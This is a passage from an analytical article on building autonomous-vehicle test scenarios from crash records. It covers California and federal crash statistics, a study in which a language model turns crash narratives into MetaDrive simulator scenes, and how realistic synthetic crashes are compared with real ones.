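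Before building their 55 intersection types, Song and colleagues coded the order of events in 168 California collision reports from 2015 to 2019. The most characteristic pattern was a collision after the AV had stopped. About 62% of the crashes were rear-end crashes. The AV was stationary in 41% of all crashes and slowing down in another 10%. In 24% of all crashes, the automated system disengaged first, and in 68% of those cases the collision followed immediately. Disengagement does not occur in crashes of human-driven cars or of driverless cars with nobody inside to take over.

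*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied NHTSA's revised typology to 322 two-party AV crashes in California from 2018 to January 2024. It found 24 types, mostly rear-end and intersection scenarios. About 51% of the crashes happened on the approach to an intersection and only 11% in the middle, where paths cross. This is consistent with AVs being hit while they are waiting or slowing down.

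### Twenty scenes from 2,295 records

Language models can turn AV crash reports into scenes in much the same way as reports of human-driven crashes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, MIT, 2026) does this with federal records. It started with 2,295 records and removed those with redacted narratives, which left 1,911. It then kept only crashes in which both the AV and the other party were going straight, turning left or turning right, because the simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235 records, about a tenth of the original total.

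Of these, 214 (91%) happened at intersections, partly because the filter removed crashes in which a vehicle was reversing or the company recorded the AV as stopped. In the California data, which include stopped AVs, 62% of crashes were at or near intersections.

Parashar and Fan sorted the 235 crashes by road type, each party's movement and whether there was a work zone. They count 25 possible combinations, or templates, of which 14 occurred. To choose a varied set of tests, they grouped the records into 20 clusters by template and narrative wording, and generated one scene per cluster. For each scene, GPT-5.2 rewrote the cluster's narratives as a single account, turned that account into settings for the simulator MetaDrive, and adjusted the speeds and starting positions to bring the vehicles closer together.

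The ego vehicle followed the same simple car-following formula that the Chalmers generator uses for drivers who are not braking. Parashar and Fan instructed the model to count a gap below 2 metres as a collision. By that measure, five of the 20 scenes ended in a collision, and four of those five had traffic cones on the road. In one of the four, the model had added the cones to a crash recorded as outside a work zone. None of the 13 ordinary intersection scenes ended in a collision.

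The threshold may miss some contacts, because Parashar and Fan describe a side collision in the traffic-circle scene, where the smallest gap they list is 3.6 metres. In the tests, the car also reacted less to cones than to vehicles, and it sometimes braked early and unsteadily when it had plenty of room.

These faults come from a formula, not from a real AV's software. Still, the cones are a reason to use AV records. NHTSA's typology has no work-zone category, but the researchers tested work zones because of the AV data, even though only 9 of the 235 crashes happened in one.

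### What the rewriting removes

In the first step, Parashar and Fan instruct GPT-5.2 not to write head-on crashes or rear-end crashes, whichever vehicle is in front. They wanted to test the AV's own braking, and a crash in which the AV is struck from behind does little to test that. When the records describe one of these excluded crashes, the model replaces it with a plausible alternative that tests the AV.

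This makes each scene more useful as a braking test but much less realistic. The new account describes a crash that nobody reported, so its frequency is unknown. The instructions even list an oncoming car that turns left across the AV's path, the left-turn crash from the earlier sections, as an example of what to avoid. In both scenes where the AV goes straight through an intersection and the other car turns left, that car now comes out of a side street.

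Some accounts also differ from the records. In five of the 20 rewritten accounts, at least one vehicle makes a different movement from the one in its label, though Parashar and Fan report that 17 of the 20 finished scenes match their templates. For one cluster, the narratives contained no useful details and the model made up the crash.

Generating one scene per cluster also changes how common each situation is. Cases with two cars going straight at an intersection without a work zone made up 44% of the records but 20% of the scenes, while cases with work zones rose from 4% to 15%. This shift is reasonable for a test set meant to be varied.

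The larger problem is that the rewritten crashes resemble those of human-driven vehicles. In them, other drivers run red lights, drift out of their lanes or pull out without enough of a gap, and NHTSA's typology already covers all of these. AV records are valuable because they differ from human records, and the filter and the rewriting remove most of that difference.

A tester could keep the struck AV as the ego vehicle, vary the follower's distance and attention, and measure how hard the AV brakes and whether it needed to. The scene format already allows a vehicle to start behind the ego vehicle. Such a test should penalise the early, unsteady braking in Parashar and Fan's results.

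### Comparing synthetic crashes with real ones

Testers who search for crashes in a simulator can check their results against real AV crash records. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real AV crashes from California. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset made by searching for situations in which the Apollo driving software would crash.

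The researchers compared the synthetic crashes in DeepScenario with real crashes by weather, light, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. The distributions differed significantly, which is unsurprising because DeepScenario had only sunny and rainy weather, one daytime and one evening hour, and no unusual road conditions. Individual synthetic crashes were still close to real ones when the researchers treated the five attributes as coordinates and measured the distance between crashes.

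This test of realism is lenient. One of its criteria accepts a synthetic crash if its distance to the nearest real crash is no greater than the largest distance between any real crash and its nearest real neighbour. None of the five attributes covers speed or the gap between vehicles, and "rear end" is the same category whether the AV hits or is hit. In 32 of the California reports, the company had entered "head on" for one vehicle and "rear end" for the other, which shows who hit whom, but these were merged into a single "rear end" label to simplify the comparison. A synthetic dataset in which the AV repeatedly rear-ends other cars could therefore match the real distribution perfectly on this measure, even though real AVs in rear-end crashes are mostly the ones hit.

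### The same crash from the other car

The objection applies less to human crash records than to the habit of always putting the AV in the place of the driver who made the mistake. Teoh and colleagues found that AVs were rarely the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Most of the remaining danger therefore comes from human drivers, and human crash records are by far the largest collection of those drivers' mistakes. If a tester puts the AV in place of the front car in a rear-end crash from CRSS, the scenario represents the most common type of AV crash and has a national weight.

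This answer doesn't cover crashes that depend on how people respond to an AV. A driver who expects the car ahead to go through on amber may hit an AV that stops. The causal analysis by Li, Wang and colleagues lends some support to this, since it found that habitual violations and expectations of certain behaviour were the main factors in intersection crashes. Crash records from human drivers also can't show which objects an AV's software will overlook.

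AV records can fill these gaps, but they have severe limits. Of the 168 California crashes, 95% happened in San Francisco, Mountain View and Palo Alto, and two companies, Waymo and Cruise, filed 94% of the reports. Cruise had 67 crashes per million test miles and Waymo had 15, so a library that counted each report once would mostly reflect problems in Cruise's early software. The federal reports cover more places but don't include mileage, so Teoh and colleagues needed mileage figures from Waymo.

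The number of reports is growing. NHTSA expects about 5,425 a year on automated driving systems, more than twice the number Parashar and Fan started with. Teoh and colleagues already consider reading the narratives by hand unsustainable, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system.

For now, a tester can use AV crash records to adjust a scenario library built from human crashes. Going by the IIHS figures, matching the crashes a car like Waymo's would have takes about seven rear-end tests with the AV in front for every one with it behind (0.60 / 0.09). A company with a new driving system shouldn't copy that ratio, because its car may still be bad at stopping for a queue, and that weakness wouldn't show up in Waymo's record.
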